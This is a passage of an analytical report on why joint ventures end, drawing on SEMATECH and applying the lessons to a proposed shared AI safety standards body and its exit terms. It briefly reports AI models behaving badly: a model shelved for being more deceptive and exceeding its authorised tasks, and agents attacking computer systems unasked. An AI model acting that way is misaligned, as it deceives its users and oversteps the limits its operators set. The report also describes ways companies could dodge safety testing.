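| 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 5 | 34% | 17% |
| 7 | 24% | 14% |
| 10 | 16% | 11% |
| 13 | 8% | 20% |

The share of ventures that survive to a given age is the product of the yearly survival rates up to that age. For example, 75% of the ventures survived the first year, 80% of those survived the second, and 80% of those survived the third, so 48% lasted at least three years. The hazard rates for later years are rough because few ventures had reached those ages.

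More than half of the ventures ended within three years, but ventures between large companies probably last longer. The typical company in this sample had only about 14 staff, and Mata and Portugal estimate that doubling the staff lowers the yearly rate of closure by about 13%. The survey also recorded what share of each company foreigners owned but not who they were, so some of the companies may not have been ventures between two firms. On the other hand, the figures miss some departures, because the survey showed no change when a foreign partner sold its shares to another foreign firm.

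### Why an ending is not necessarily a failure

Many studies count a joint venture as unstable if one partner buys out the other, even at a price that pleases both, just as they would if the venture went bankrupt. Yan and Zeng (1999), in *International Joint Venture Instability*, criticise earlier research for not defining instability clearly or consistently and for leaving its connection with performance vague. They also object that researchers look only at how a venture ends and ignore how it developed. They would use the term for a process of change, which may be good or bad for the owners.

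Researchers can avoid part of the problem by estimating a separate hazard rate for each kind of ending. If 100 ventures are operating at the start of a year, and partners buy out ten and close five that year, the hazard rate is 10% for buyouts and 5% for closures. A venture that one partner has bought can no longer close as a joint venture, so researchers also drop it from the count of ventures that could still close. They do the same with ventures too young to have been observed at later ages.

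Buyouts are the most common ending in several samples. Robert Hauswald and Ulrich Hege followed 193 American ventures with two parent companies between 1985 and 2000. One partner bought out the other in 32% of them, and 20% closed or went to an outside buyer, according to figures reported by de Frutos and Kittsteiner. Buyouts were therefore about 62% of all endings, close to Ankura's two thirds. The remaining 48% had not ended in either way by 2000, and some were probably still young, so both percentages would be higher over the ventures' full lives. *Ownership and Control in Joint Ventures* (Hauswald and Hege, 2011), a later version of the research, covers 1,248 American ventures announced in the same years but is about how partners divide ownership.

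Hennart, Kim and Zeng studied 355 stakes that Japanese companies held in American manufacturers, some in joint ventures and some in wholly owned subsidiaries. After controlling for other differences, they found that the companies were more likely to end their stakes in joint ventures. The whole difference came from sales, since the companies were no more likely to liquidate a joint venture than a subsidiary. Hennart and colleagues conclude that joint ventures have shorter lives but that it is dangerous to read this as a higher rate of failure.

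Researchers can also judge an ending by how the parent companies' share prices react. An event study compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price that general market movements would predict. Reuer used this method in his doctoral dissertation, *Joint venture ownership changes and parent firm performance*, as part of a study of several hundred ventures, which he sorted into nine types of ownership change. He found that an ending often reduced the value of the parent companies but raised it in some well-defined circumstances. He also notes that keeping a venture going can tie up money and staff that the partners could put to better use.

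Investors value only what the parent companies gain or lose. If AI companies' share prices rose after they closed a shared safety body, the closure could still have been bad for everyone else.

### What leads to a buyout and what leads to a closure

Buyouts and closures generally have different causes. In the Portuguese data, larger ventures and those with more university graduates on the staff were less likely to close, but neither feature affected the chance of a buyout. Existing companies that became joint ventures were also less likely to close than ventures the partners had set up from nothing. Mata and Portugal estimate that the yearly rate of closure was about 25% lower if the company had been wholly Portuguese and about 43% lower if it had been wholly foreign.

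Buyouts depended more on ownership. Each extra ten percentage points of foreign ownership raised the yearly rate of foreign buyouts by about 14% and lowered that of Portuguese buyouts by about 10%. A foreign buyout was more than seven times as likely if foreigners had owned the entire company before the joint venture, so many of these buyouts may have returned the company to its former owner. *The Termination of International Joint Ventures* (Mata and Portugal, 2015), the published version, adds that a partner that increases its share after the start is also more likely to end up owning the whole company. A new safety body with several roughly equal owners would have no former owner and no obvious buyer, and it would belong to the group that closed most often in Portugal.

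Among Kogut's 92 ventures, buyouts were more likely in industries with few competitors and in those that grew unexpectedly. His example is a power-generation venture between Asea Brown Boveri (ABB) and Westinghouse. The industry was mature and had few competitors, so when the venture ended, one partner taking over the existing plants would be better for the industry than both partners building new ones.

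*The Stability of Joint Ventures* (Kogut, 1989) used questionnaires and industry statistics to test the idea that partners are less likely to dissolve a venture if they have other business agreements with each other, because a quarrel over one venture could damage the rest of the relationship. Other joint ventures and licences between the partners lowered the rate of termination, but supply contracts had no effect, according to a summary in *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures* (Konara, Stone and Mohr). Perhaps a partner can replace a supplier more easily than a licensed technology.

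### When the partners compete elsewhere

In the same article, Kogut found that rivalry between partners works against the steadying effect of their other agreements. Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, studied rivalry more directly in electronics joint ventures. They used event history analysis, which includes hazard models, to identify which features of a venture predicted failure. They found that ventures whose partners competed outside the agreement were significantly less likely to survive.

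This is probably the most important result for an AI safety body, because its owners would compete in almost everything else. Electronics is a closer comparison than most industries, because products change quickly and a technical lead is valuable. But the ventures Park and Russo studied existed to make money for their owners. A rival might leave such a venture because it had learned what it wanted or no longer wished to strengthen a competitor. If a safety body published its methods, owners would have less reason to leave after learning them, but they might still leave to avoid strengthening a competitor.

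The number of partners also matters, though the evidence is mixed. Konara and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Chung and Beamish in which ventures with more partners were less likely to end before the first change in their structure, but more likely to end after it. If a partner's departure counts as such a change, a body with six owners could be quite stable until one left. A 2017 study in the same review found that ventures in emerging economies were more likely to end if one partner was financially much stronger than the other.

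Konara, Stone and Mohr's own 2020 study, the most recent discussed here, covers 459 ventures in China that began between 1985 and 2010. By the end of 2014, the foreign partner had bought or left 110 of them (24%). The researchers expected foreign partners to be more inclined to buy if the country had become less risky or if there were many other partners to manage. They found that both factors affected buyouts more than they affected decisions to leave. The sample includes only these 110 ventures and those still running, so it may leave out some ventures that ended, and the 24% is not comparable with the Portuguese figures.

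The rest of the evidence is older, mostly from ventures that began before 2000. Manufacturers in the 1980s often needed a local partner to enter a foreign market, so their ventures are a poor comparison for AI companies that already sell worldwide. The older samples are more useful for questions that depend less on the period, such as whether rivals find it harder to stay together.

### Whether ventures become safer with age

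Mata and Portugal set out to test two theories of how a joint venture's hazard rate changes with age. The rate should fall if partners come to trust each other over time, and rise if they learn what they needed from each other.

A falling rate of endings is weaker evidence of trust than it looks. In one example, half of 160 ventures have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half never end. In the first year, 40 of the 160 end, a rate of 25%. In the second, 20 of the remaining 120 end, or about 17%. The rate falls because the fragile ventures end first, even though no venture has become less likely to end. Mixed groups can't produce a rising rate in this way, so a rise is better evidence that something has changed inside the ventures.

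Mata and Portugal allowed for the possibility that some ventures would never end in a particular way. They found that the rates of closure and of buyouts by the foreign partner fell for the first five or six years and then rose, though the statistical support for the later rise is fairly weak. The rate of buyouts by the Portuguese partner stayed roughly constant. They think foreign partners gradually learned how to operate in Portugal on their own, while Portuguese partners found the foreigners' technology harder to learn.

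Park and Russo found nearly the opposite pattern in electronics, where the failure rate rose to a peak in the middle years and then fell. The two studies cover different industries, and Park and Russo counted failures separately from buyouts, so it would be unwise to base the length of a lock-up on either curve. Still, the median lock-up in Ankura's contracts lasts five years, which is about when the risk began to rise again in Portugal.

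### Whether exit clauses shorten ventures

Hennart and colleagues note that many joint venture contracts let the partners sell their stakes to each other at specific intervals. They reason that these clauses make leaving easier and so should shorten ventures by increasing sales, but not liquidations. Their results fit this prediction, since joint ventures ended more often by sale but no more often by liquidation.

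The same results could occur without exit clauses. In a joint venture, the other partner is always a potential buyer that knows the business well, while a company selling a wholly owned subsidiary has to find an outside buyer. Sales should therefore be more common in joint ventures whatever the contract terms, so comparing joint ventures with subsidiaries can't separate the effect of an exit clause from the effect of having a partner.

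Comparing ventures with and without exit clauses would also fail to show whether the clauses affect how long ventures last, because partners choose whether to include them. Suppose that 100 of 200 ventures have partners who are unsure of each other, and 20% of these ventures end each year. The other 100 have confident partners, and 5% end each year. Exit clauses make no difference to either rate, but 80 of the unsure pairs write one and only 20 of the confident pairs do. Among the 100 ventures with a clause, 17 will end in the first year (16 from the unsure group and one from the confident group). Among the 100 without, eight will end (four from each group), so the clause appears to roughly double the risk of ending even though it has no effect.

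The ABB and Westinghouse venture illustrates this selection problem. The contract gave ABB a call option and Westinghouse a put option. Kogut thought Westinghouse was probably already leaving the business, and had agreed to a joint venture either because it could not yet commit to selling or because ABB needed help until it could run the American operations alone. If ABB later bought the rest, the options would have made the sale easier, but Westinghouse would already have been planning to sell when it signed the contract.

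*The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures* reports that, in its sample, assets in joint ventures earned higher returns than assets in wholly owned subsidiaries, except in ventures whose contracts contained options. The options might have weakened the partners' effort, as some of the models in the previous section predict, or partners might have written options mainly for businesses whose prospects they doubted.

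Selection can also hide the harm a clause does. Large companies with good lawyers probably write more detailed exit terms, and larger ventures are less likely to close. If so, a clause that shortened ventures could appear harmless because the ventures least likely to close used it most. A better test would use a change unrelated to the partners' expectations, such as a new law that gave exit rights to the owners of existing ventures. Without such evidence, it seems reasonable to believe that an easy exit clause speeds up a buyout once a partner wants one, but nobody can say how much it shortens the average venture.

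### SEMATECH, a research consortium of rivals

The closest precedent for a shared AI safety body is probably a research consortium of competing companies. In 1987, American chipmakers that were losing sales to Japanese rivals formed SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing technology. It had 14 members, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The US Defense Department agreed to pay half of its $200 million annual budget.

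SEMATECH was a consortium funded by members' annual dues, so leaving did not require the options and valuations of an equity joint venture. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) reports that a departing member had to give two years' notice. According to *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003), the original dues were 1% of a company's semiconductor revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of 15% of the members' half of the budget. With the members' half at $100 million, the maximum was $15 million a year. If dues continued during the notice period, one of the largest members would have paid up to $30 million after deciding to leave.

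The cap also protected the members that stayed, because one departure could remove at most 15% of the members' contributions, compared with 20% in the earlier example of a laboratory with five equal members.

Irwin and Klenow consider two reasons a company might join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that benefits the whole industry. Each is tempted to leave and let the others fund it, so government money and special benefits for members are essential. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members save money by doing research once that each would otherwise do separately, so they have a reason to stay even without a subsidy. Irwin and Klenow found that members spent slightly less on research relative to their sales, and took this as support for the sharing hypothesis. Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of their results and argue that lower spending doesn't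 rule out the commitment hypothesis.

The distinction is useful even if SEMATECH's own case is unclear. AI companies would have a reason to share the cost of safety tests that each would otherwise have to build for itself, but each would be tempted to stop paying for research that outsiders could use just as well.

### Why members left

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its money on its own work, including building a factory to demonstrate better manufacturing methods. In 1989 it moved money from manufacturing methods to contracts with equipment makers. An internal study had found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which threatened the suppliers' survival. By 1991, about 48% of SEMATECH's budget went to outside research, and it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

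Not every SEMATECH member wanted it to focus on helping equipment suppliers. For its 1992 report *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program*, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, asked the 14 original members what they were getting for their money. Of the 13 that replied, eight said they were at least breaking even by 1991, though two of these had only just begun to. Three gave no overall answer. The other two, Harris and LSI Logic, had not received the returns they expected. Both had been more interested in the original plan to improve production than in helping suppliers develop the next generation of equipment. Micron Technology, which had recently announced that it would leave, did not reply.

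Flamm and Wang count three withdrawals in 1992, "for a variety of reasons". GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH*, published in September 1992, lists only LSI Logic and Micron. The third may have been Harris, which had made the same complaint as LSI Logic, or NCR, which stopped being a separate member because AT&T had bought it.

It is unclear how strictly SEMATECH applied the notice period. In July 1992 Micron had only recently announced its plans to leave, yet by September GAO listed it as having withdrawn. GAO may have counted the announcement as the departure, or SEMATECH may have let Micron go early.

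Members also had less to lose by leaving than before. SEMATECH's contracts with suppliers had originally given members the exclusive right to buy new equipment for a year. In 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to a right to order and receive the equipment first, because the suppliers needed to sell worldwide to survive. The president of the research firm VLSI Research warned, according to GAO, that companies would have little reason to pay dues if outsiders received comparable benefits. But neither Harris nor LSI Logic mentioned the weaker purchasing right when they described their disappointment to GAO, so the change of programme is the better explanation for LSI Logic's departure.

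A majority of SEMATECH's members could thus change its programme for good reasons and leave a minority paying for work it had not signed up for. A shared safety body would face the same problem if, for example, it moved from testing models to writing standards. Requiring every owner's consent for such a change would protect the minority but could leave the body stuck with an outdated programme.

### What happened to SEMATECH afterwards

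SEMATECH survived the departures. It had adopted a new long-range plan by the end of 1992, and in 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers. Government funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal year 1996. The members then contributed more than they had before, which Flamm and Wang take as a sign that they found the consortium worth the money. By 1999 it had become International SEMATECH, and it later had 13 members, five of them foreign.

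In 1992 SEMATECH officials suggested that federal support could continue until one of the largest members left because it was no longer getting enough out of the consortium. This would have given the government a simple test of whether the work was still useful. But it would also have made one company's departure far more damaging, since the others would have lost the government's half of the budget at the same time. A large member could have threatened to leave in order to get the research programme it wanted.

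A member can also use an ordinary exit notice to bargain, as Motorola did in the late 1990s. It told SEMATECH that it would leave in two years unless the research priorities moved closer to its interests, according to Tech Monitor. Motorola was contributing $20 million a year and had 20 staff at the site. The long notice period gave SEMATECH time to negotiate or find other funding. It also let Motorola press for changes while it still had access to the research.

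Two more companies left at the end of 2002. Semiconductor Digest's *Two firms leave International SEMATECH* reports that people in the industry thought the two had contributed at least $20 million of that year's $140 million budget. Ten members remained, but SEMATECH expected to have more than $150 million to spend the next year because it was sharing in research in Albany, New York, that had other funding. A Federal Register notice (2015) listed several further withdrawals, including LSI Corporation, the successor to LSI Logic, but membership was still open.

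SEMATECH continued for more than two decades after its first members left. Its main known restraint on leaving was a notice period. Its early members all faced competition from Japan, and most could point to better equipment or lower costs in return for their dues.

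## Why an AI company in a race might abandon a shared safety entity

A shared safety entity is an organisation through which rival AI companies jointly do safety research, testing or standard-setting. A company might leave one because it could gain more by leaving, even if it thought the work was excellent. LSI Logic, by contrast, left SEMATECH because the work no longer suited it.

### The condition for staying

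Let S be what a company gains by remaining a member, L what it gains by leaving, and C what leaving costs it, such as a fee or a damaged reputation. The company stays as long as

S ≥ L − C.

Suppose, for illustration, that staying in the safety entity is worth 10 to a company, and leaving at once would win it a lead over its rivals worth 60. If the company loses nothing by leaving, it will leave, because 60 is more than 10. It would stay only if leaving also meant losing at least 50.

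The 10 might include cheaper testing, a say in the industry's standards and a better reputation with customers. It doesn't include what the public gains from safer models, so the company would still leave even if the entity were worth 500 to everyone else.

Race pressure, the gain from moving faster than rivals or the loss from moving slower, raises L. Suppose the first company to build a much more capable model wins a prize worth 300, and leaving raises this company's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, so leaving is worth 60. If the company were a year ahead of its rivals, leaving might raise its chance by only two points, worth 6, and it would stay. The pressure is therefore greatest when rivals are close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that American frontier companies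 are "rarely more than a few months apart".

A company may also leave because it expects a rival to. Suppose the company that would gain only 6 by leaving would lose 20 if it stayed and its rival left, because it would be bound by rules that no longer slowed the rival. If both left, neither would gain anything. The company prefers to stay as long as the rival does, since staying is then worth 10. But if the rival has a probability p of leaving, staying is worth 10 − 30p on average and leaving is worth 6 − 6p. Leaving is better once p is above one in six, so two such companies could end an entity that both wanted to keep.

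How much a member gives up also depends on what the entity demands. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a forecasting model's estimates of how much several kinds of restraint would slow AI progress. Delaying pretraining (the first and largest stage of building an AI model) by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. A rule against using each new AI model for AI research during its first 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months.

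A company that kept to that waiting period when its rivals didn't could lose most of a lead measured in months. A company probably has much less reason to abandon an entity that only reviews models before release, although it would still lose sales if a release were late.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a shared body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

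In Hassabis's plan, companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger was serious enough. The industry would provide most of the funding.

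The plan had powerful supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Fortune (2026). But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House drafted an executive order to create a regulator run jointly with the industry, but the order stalled. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information.

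OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's name and timetable come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published nine days later. The three companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

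SAFA would write rules on how companies test models before release and report safety incidents, spell out how they should carry out their existing safety promises, and set up a scheme to accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, which a centre in the US Commerce Department already does to some extent. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

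These accounts describe a standards body, not an equity joint venture, and 李 reports that its membership terms are unsettled. If SAFA has members instead of shareholders, a company that leaves will have no shares to sell and no buyout price to negotiate, and it may be able to resign by letter. Founders who want to make leaving harder would have to restrict it in the membership terms or choose another legal form.

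FINRA is a poor guide here because American law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, whereas an AI company could leave SAFA and keep selling its models. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC backs it, and that SAFA has no equivalent backer and is unlikely to get one.

Competition from companies outside the body also makes leaving more attractive. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, although their models could come under the standards if they became capable enough. Until then, SAFA's members would face delays that some of their competitors would not. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which is also outside the body, accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise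 of safety.

His accusation points to a legal risk, since competition law limits what rivals may agree on. In September 2026 Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. Later that month he and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that appears to approve regular meetings to set safety standards. Austin thinks the administration could still use competition law against any coordination it disliked. In the base example, a 10% chance of a penalty worth 50 would cut the value of staying from 10 to 5. The legal risk would also give a company that wanted to leave for other reasons an acceptable excuse.

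### Two older bodies

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, already brings many of the same companies together. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members share safety research and information about threats and weaknesses in their models. The Forum has published what it expects of companies that want to join, but it doesn't appear to have published a notice period, an exit fee or any other terms for leaving.

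The Forum has survived several years of intense competition, but this is only weak evidence that SAFA would. The Forum doesn't delay its members' releases, so a member would gain very little speed by leaving. A body with stricter demands would put more strain on its members, and the electronics ventures that Park and Russo studied suggest that rivals already find it hard to stay together. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that founding another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions mainly to respond to public worry.

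Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include universities and campaign groups. Two members left in 2020. Baidu, the only large Chinese company in the group, did not renew its membership, and Wired noted that relations between China and the United States were strained at the time. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned that October, writing that it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of its member companies.

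There is no sign that either left to move faster. But Access Now's complaint suggests that a shared body can also fail by requiring little of the companies. They then have no reason to leave, and the members that care most about its purpose may leave first. A low departure rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a safety body works.

### What the companies have done with their own promises

No AI company has yet had to choose between a strict shared safety body and a large lead. The closest evidence is how the companies have treated safety promises they made individually.

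In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded its safety measures. In February 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. In the new version, it argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

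OpenAI had allowed for a similar retreat in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

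Under both documents, a company's caution depends partly on what its rivals do, like the company in the earlier example that stays only while its rival does. This is a bad sign for a safety body whose members expect each other to leave. But it also suggests that a body that reliably bound all the leading companies would remove the reason these companies give for loosening their own rules. Amodei (2026) makes this case for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks it would give developers time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage, though he notes that some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support.

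The companies' conduct in late 2026 looks better than those documents would suggest. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

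Holding back GPT-6.1 presumably cost OpenAI sales while Google was releasing new models quickly. But customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. A harder test would be whether a company would hold back a model that customers loved but a safety body thought dangerous.

Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's estimate of two to three days is for how much later the industry would reach dangerous capabilities. Even if that delay is short, a company can lose several weeks of sales from a new model.

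Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Amodei (2026), who is not a neutral judge, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

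These two decisions are evidence that leading companies will accept delays of several weeks, even when no outside body forces them to. They are much weaker evidence that a company would accept a delay of six months, or one that a rival had voted for. Each company also chose its own timing and could have reversed its decision at any time. The main reason to have a shared body is that it would take away some of that freedom, but this also gives companies a reason to leave.

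Companies may also join a safety body just after a scare, when S is unusually high, and want to leave two years later, when the scare has faded and a rival is about to release something impressive. Governments and customers pay more attention to safety after a scare, so membership is worth more. One such scare came when a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote in his September essay that this incident was part of the reason he had come to favour a slower pace.

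### How a company can abandon the body without resigning

Formal exit is the easiest kind of abandonment to recognise. A company gives notice, stops paying and no longer has to follow the entity's rules. Because formal exit is so visible, it is also the kind most likely to bring bad publicity or attention from regulators, so a company may prefer a less obvious way to abandon the entity.

A company can remain a member but withhold what the body needs. It might send junior engineers instead of its best safety researchers, supply data late, or give the testers a weaker version of a model than the one it intends to sell. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would share models "up to 30 days" before release, so sharing one just two days before might technically comply. Because the plan ties review to release, a company could also keep its strongest model in-house and use it to build the next one without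 having to submit it.

Suppose a company stays a member but withholds its cooperation. It keeps 8 of the 10 that membership is worth, because outsiders notice little, and gains 45 of the possible 60 from moving faster, for a total of 53. Leaving openly would be worth 60 if exit were free, but only 50 if exit cost 10. A modest exit cost would therefore lead the company to remain a member but still not cooperate.

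A company can also stop the body from acting by forcing a deadlock. Safety tests go out of date quickly, and Hassabis suggests updating them perhaps every quarter. If new tests needed every member's consent, one company could refuse for a year while its models moved far beyond the old ones. It could object to the threshold for counting a model as "frontier", or to the choice of auditors, and many of its objections might sound reasonable. As with manufactured deadlocks in commercial ventures, the other members would struggle to prove bad faith. Unlike a commercial partner, the company might not want a buyout, because the delay alone would be valuable enough.

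A company could in effect abandon the body by taking control of it, while appearing to the public to spend more on safety. If the body were an equity joint venture, a rich member could buy the others' shares, perhaps through a shotgun clause after a deadlock, and then weaken the tests or close the body. In an association without shares, it could get a similar result by supplying so much of the money or computing power that the staff would not risk offending it. Competition authorities might object to one AI company owning the body that tests its rivals, but they would have less reason to notice the body's dependence on donated computing power.

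Finally, a company can hire the body's staff. People who can test the most capable models are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a non-profit body could. The staff would also know a lot about weaknesses in rivals' models. In 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of his colleagues from the start-up Inflection AI, which survived but had to change its business. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's technology, so the start-up's investors got something back. A safety body that lost its best testers in the same way might get nothing, and the company that hired them could truthfully say that it was still a member and had just expanded its own safety team.

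## Exit terms that could hold a racing AI company, clause by clause

Economists who study exit usually assume that the owners would gain by parting, and study how to leave the business with the owner that values it most. But a safety body may still be useful to other people when its owners would gain by parting. Suppose three AI companies each gain 10 from a shared body, and the public gains 500. One company could gain 60 by leaving, after which the body would close. The three companies together would be 30 better off, so an exit clause written purely for the owners' joint benefit would let the company leave, even though the public would lose 500.

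Exit terms for a safety body therefore have to discourage its owners from leaving in some cases where leaving would suit them. The terms can do this by reducing the gain from leaving (L) or raising the cost of leaving (C) in the earlier condition for staying.

Proposals for joint safety work seem to deal more with what companies should promise than with how they could leave. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes coordinated pausing, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. In one version the companies sign a contract with each other, and in another each company signs its own contract with the same outside auditor.

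Felstead leaves the detailed structure of such agreements to later work, so the tests of each clause below are original analysis except where a source is cited. They adapt commercial exit terms to a safety body and use illustrative numbers.

### Long notice with continuing duties

A notice period keeps a company bound by the body's rules for some time after it announces its exit. SEMATECH required two years' notice. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) gives twelve months as the default for treaties that allow withdrawal, but cites a sample in which more than half of the treaties depart from it.

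In the base example, staying is worth 10 to a company and an immediate lead is worth 60. Suppose the lead loses 20% of its value for each month the company has to wait, because its rivals are catching up. After six months it is worth 60 × 0.8⁶, or about 15.7. That is still more than 10, so six months' notice alone wouldn't stop the company from leaving.

Now suppose a company that leaves also forfeits 20 of capital and loses licences worth 15. Without a notice period, it would still gain 25 by leaving, so it would go. If it also had to give notice, it would lose 19.3 by leaving, so it would stay.

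| Exit terms | Value of leaving with a lead worth 60 | Value of leaving with a lead worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 200 |
| Forfeits of 35 | 25 | 165 |
| Six months' notice | 15.7 | 52.4 |
| Twelve months' notice | 4.1 (stays) | 13.7 |
| Six months' notice and forfeits | −19.3 (stays) | 17.4 |
| Twelve months' notice and forfeits | −30.9 (stays) | −21.3 (stays) |

A company whose lead is worth 200 leaves despite the six months' notice and the forfeits. Seven months' notice would have been just enough to keep it in, but the drafters could not have known that.

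How fast the lead shrinks matters as much as how long the notice period is. If the lead shrank by 3% a month instead of 20%, a lead worth 60 would still be worth 50 after six months, and the company would leave even if it lost 35 by doing so. Notice therefore works best when rivals are close behind, which is also when race pressure is greatest. It works badly against a company that is far ahead, or one whose lead grows because its models speed up its own research.

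All of this assumes that the company obeys the rules during the notice period. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) point out in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* that countries don't always obey a treaty's rules until they formally leave it. If the company ignores its duties from the day it gives notice, it gains the full 60, loses 35 and is left with 25, as if there were no notice period. To hold the company, the agreement would need a further penalty of at least 15 on average. If the body had only an even chance of proving the breach, the penalty would have to be at least 30.

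A company might also build its lead in secret before it gives notice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is high enough, the firms can restrain themselves without a contract, partly because each expects the other to respond if it speeds up. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

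This suggests that the notice period should start only once the departing company has shown auditors its most capable internal model. The company should also lose its vote and its access to rivals' confidential information when it gives notice. Otherwise it could spend the period bargaining over the research programme, as Motorola did at SEMATECH, or collecting its rivals' secrets.

### Forfeited capital and lost licences

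A company can lose capital by leaving only if it would have got the money back by staying. A safety body that spends its members' dues on staff and computing has nothing to return, so past dues give a company no financial reason to stay. To create one, the founders would need a separate deposit from each company, which the body would return after, say, five years of membership in good standing. The body would have to collect a new deposit before it returned the old one, or the company could then leave without losing a deposit.

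If the other members received the forfeited deposit, they would have a reason to drive a company out. Spending the money on testing beyond the normal budget would be safer. The founders could set the deposit at roughly the cost of replacing the company's staff, data and dues, which would also help defend the forfeiture if the company challenged it in court as a penalty.

Taking away licences is riskier. A company that has just left to move faster may most need the body's tests, and it would have to release its next model without them. The body could let former members keep using safety tests and fixes, perhaps for a fee, and withdraw only commercial benefits such as its certification mark and early access to new standards. The company would then lose less by leaving. If this part of its loss were 5 instead of 15, it would give up 25 in total, and leaving at once would be worth 35.

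### Members that stay in name only

None of these terms affects a company that remains a member but stops cooperating. In the earlier example, this was worth 53 to the company, with 8 from being seen as a member and 45 from moving faster. Once the company loses 19.3 by leaving, its best choice by far becomes to stay and quietly stop cooperating.

The agreement could treat serious non-cooperation as a departure. If a company refused auditors access or repeatedly supplied models late, an independent panel could declare that it had left, and the company would lose its deposit and licences. But even if the panel caught every violation, the company would still end up with 18 (53 − 35), more than the 10 it gets by cooperating.

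The body would therefore also have to reduce what a company gains by holding back. Suppose its testers had direct access to internal models, and this access cut the gain from 45 to 15 and gave the panel a 50% chance of proving a breach. Not cooperating would then be worth 5.5 on average (8 + 15 − 17.5), and the company would do better to cooperate. Exit terms depend heavily on such access, because without it a company has no need to leave.

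### Getting a remedy before the race is over

Ordinary legal disputes take too long to restrain a company in a race. The valuation of Hulu took more than 19 months, and the founders of TransPerfect fought for about four years. If a lead worth 60 lost 20% of its value each month, it would be worth less than 1 after 19 months. A court order to resume safety testing would arrive after the company had taken nearly all of its advantage.

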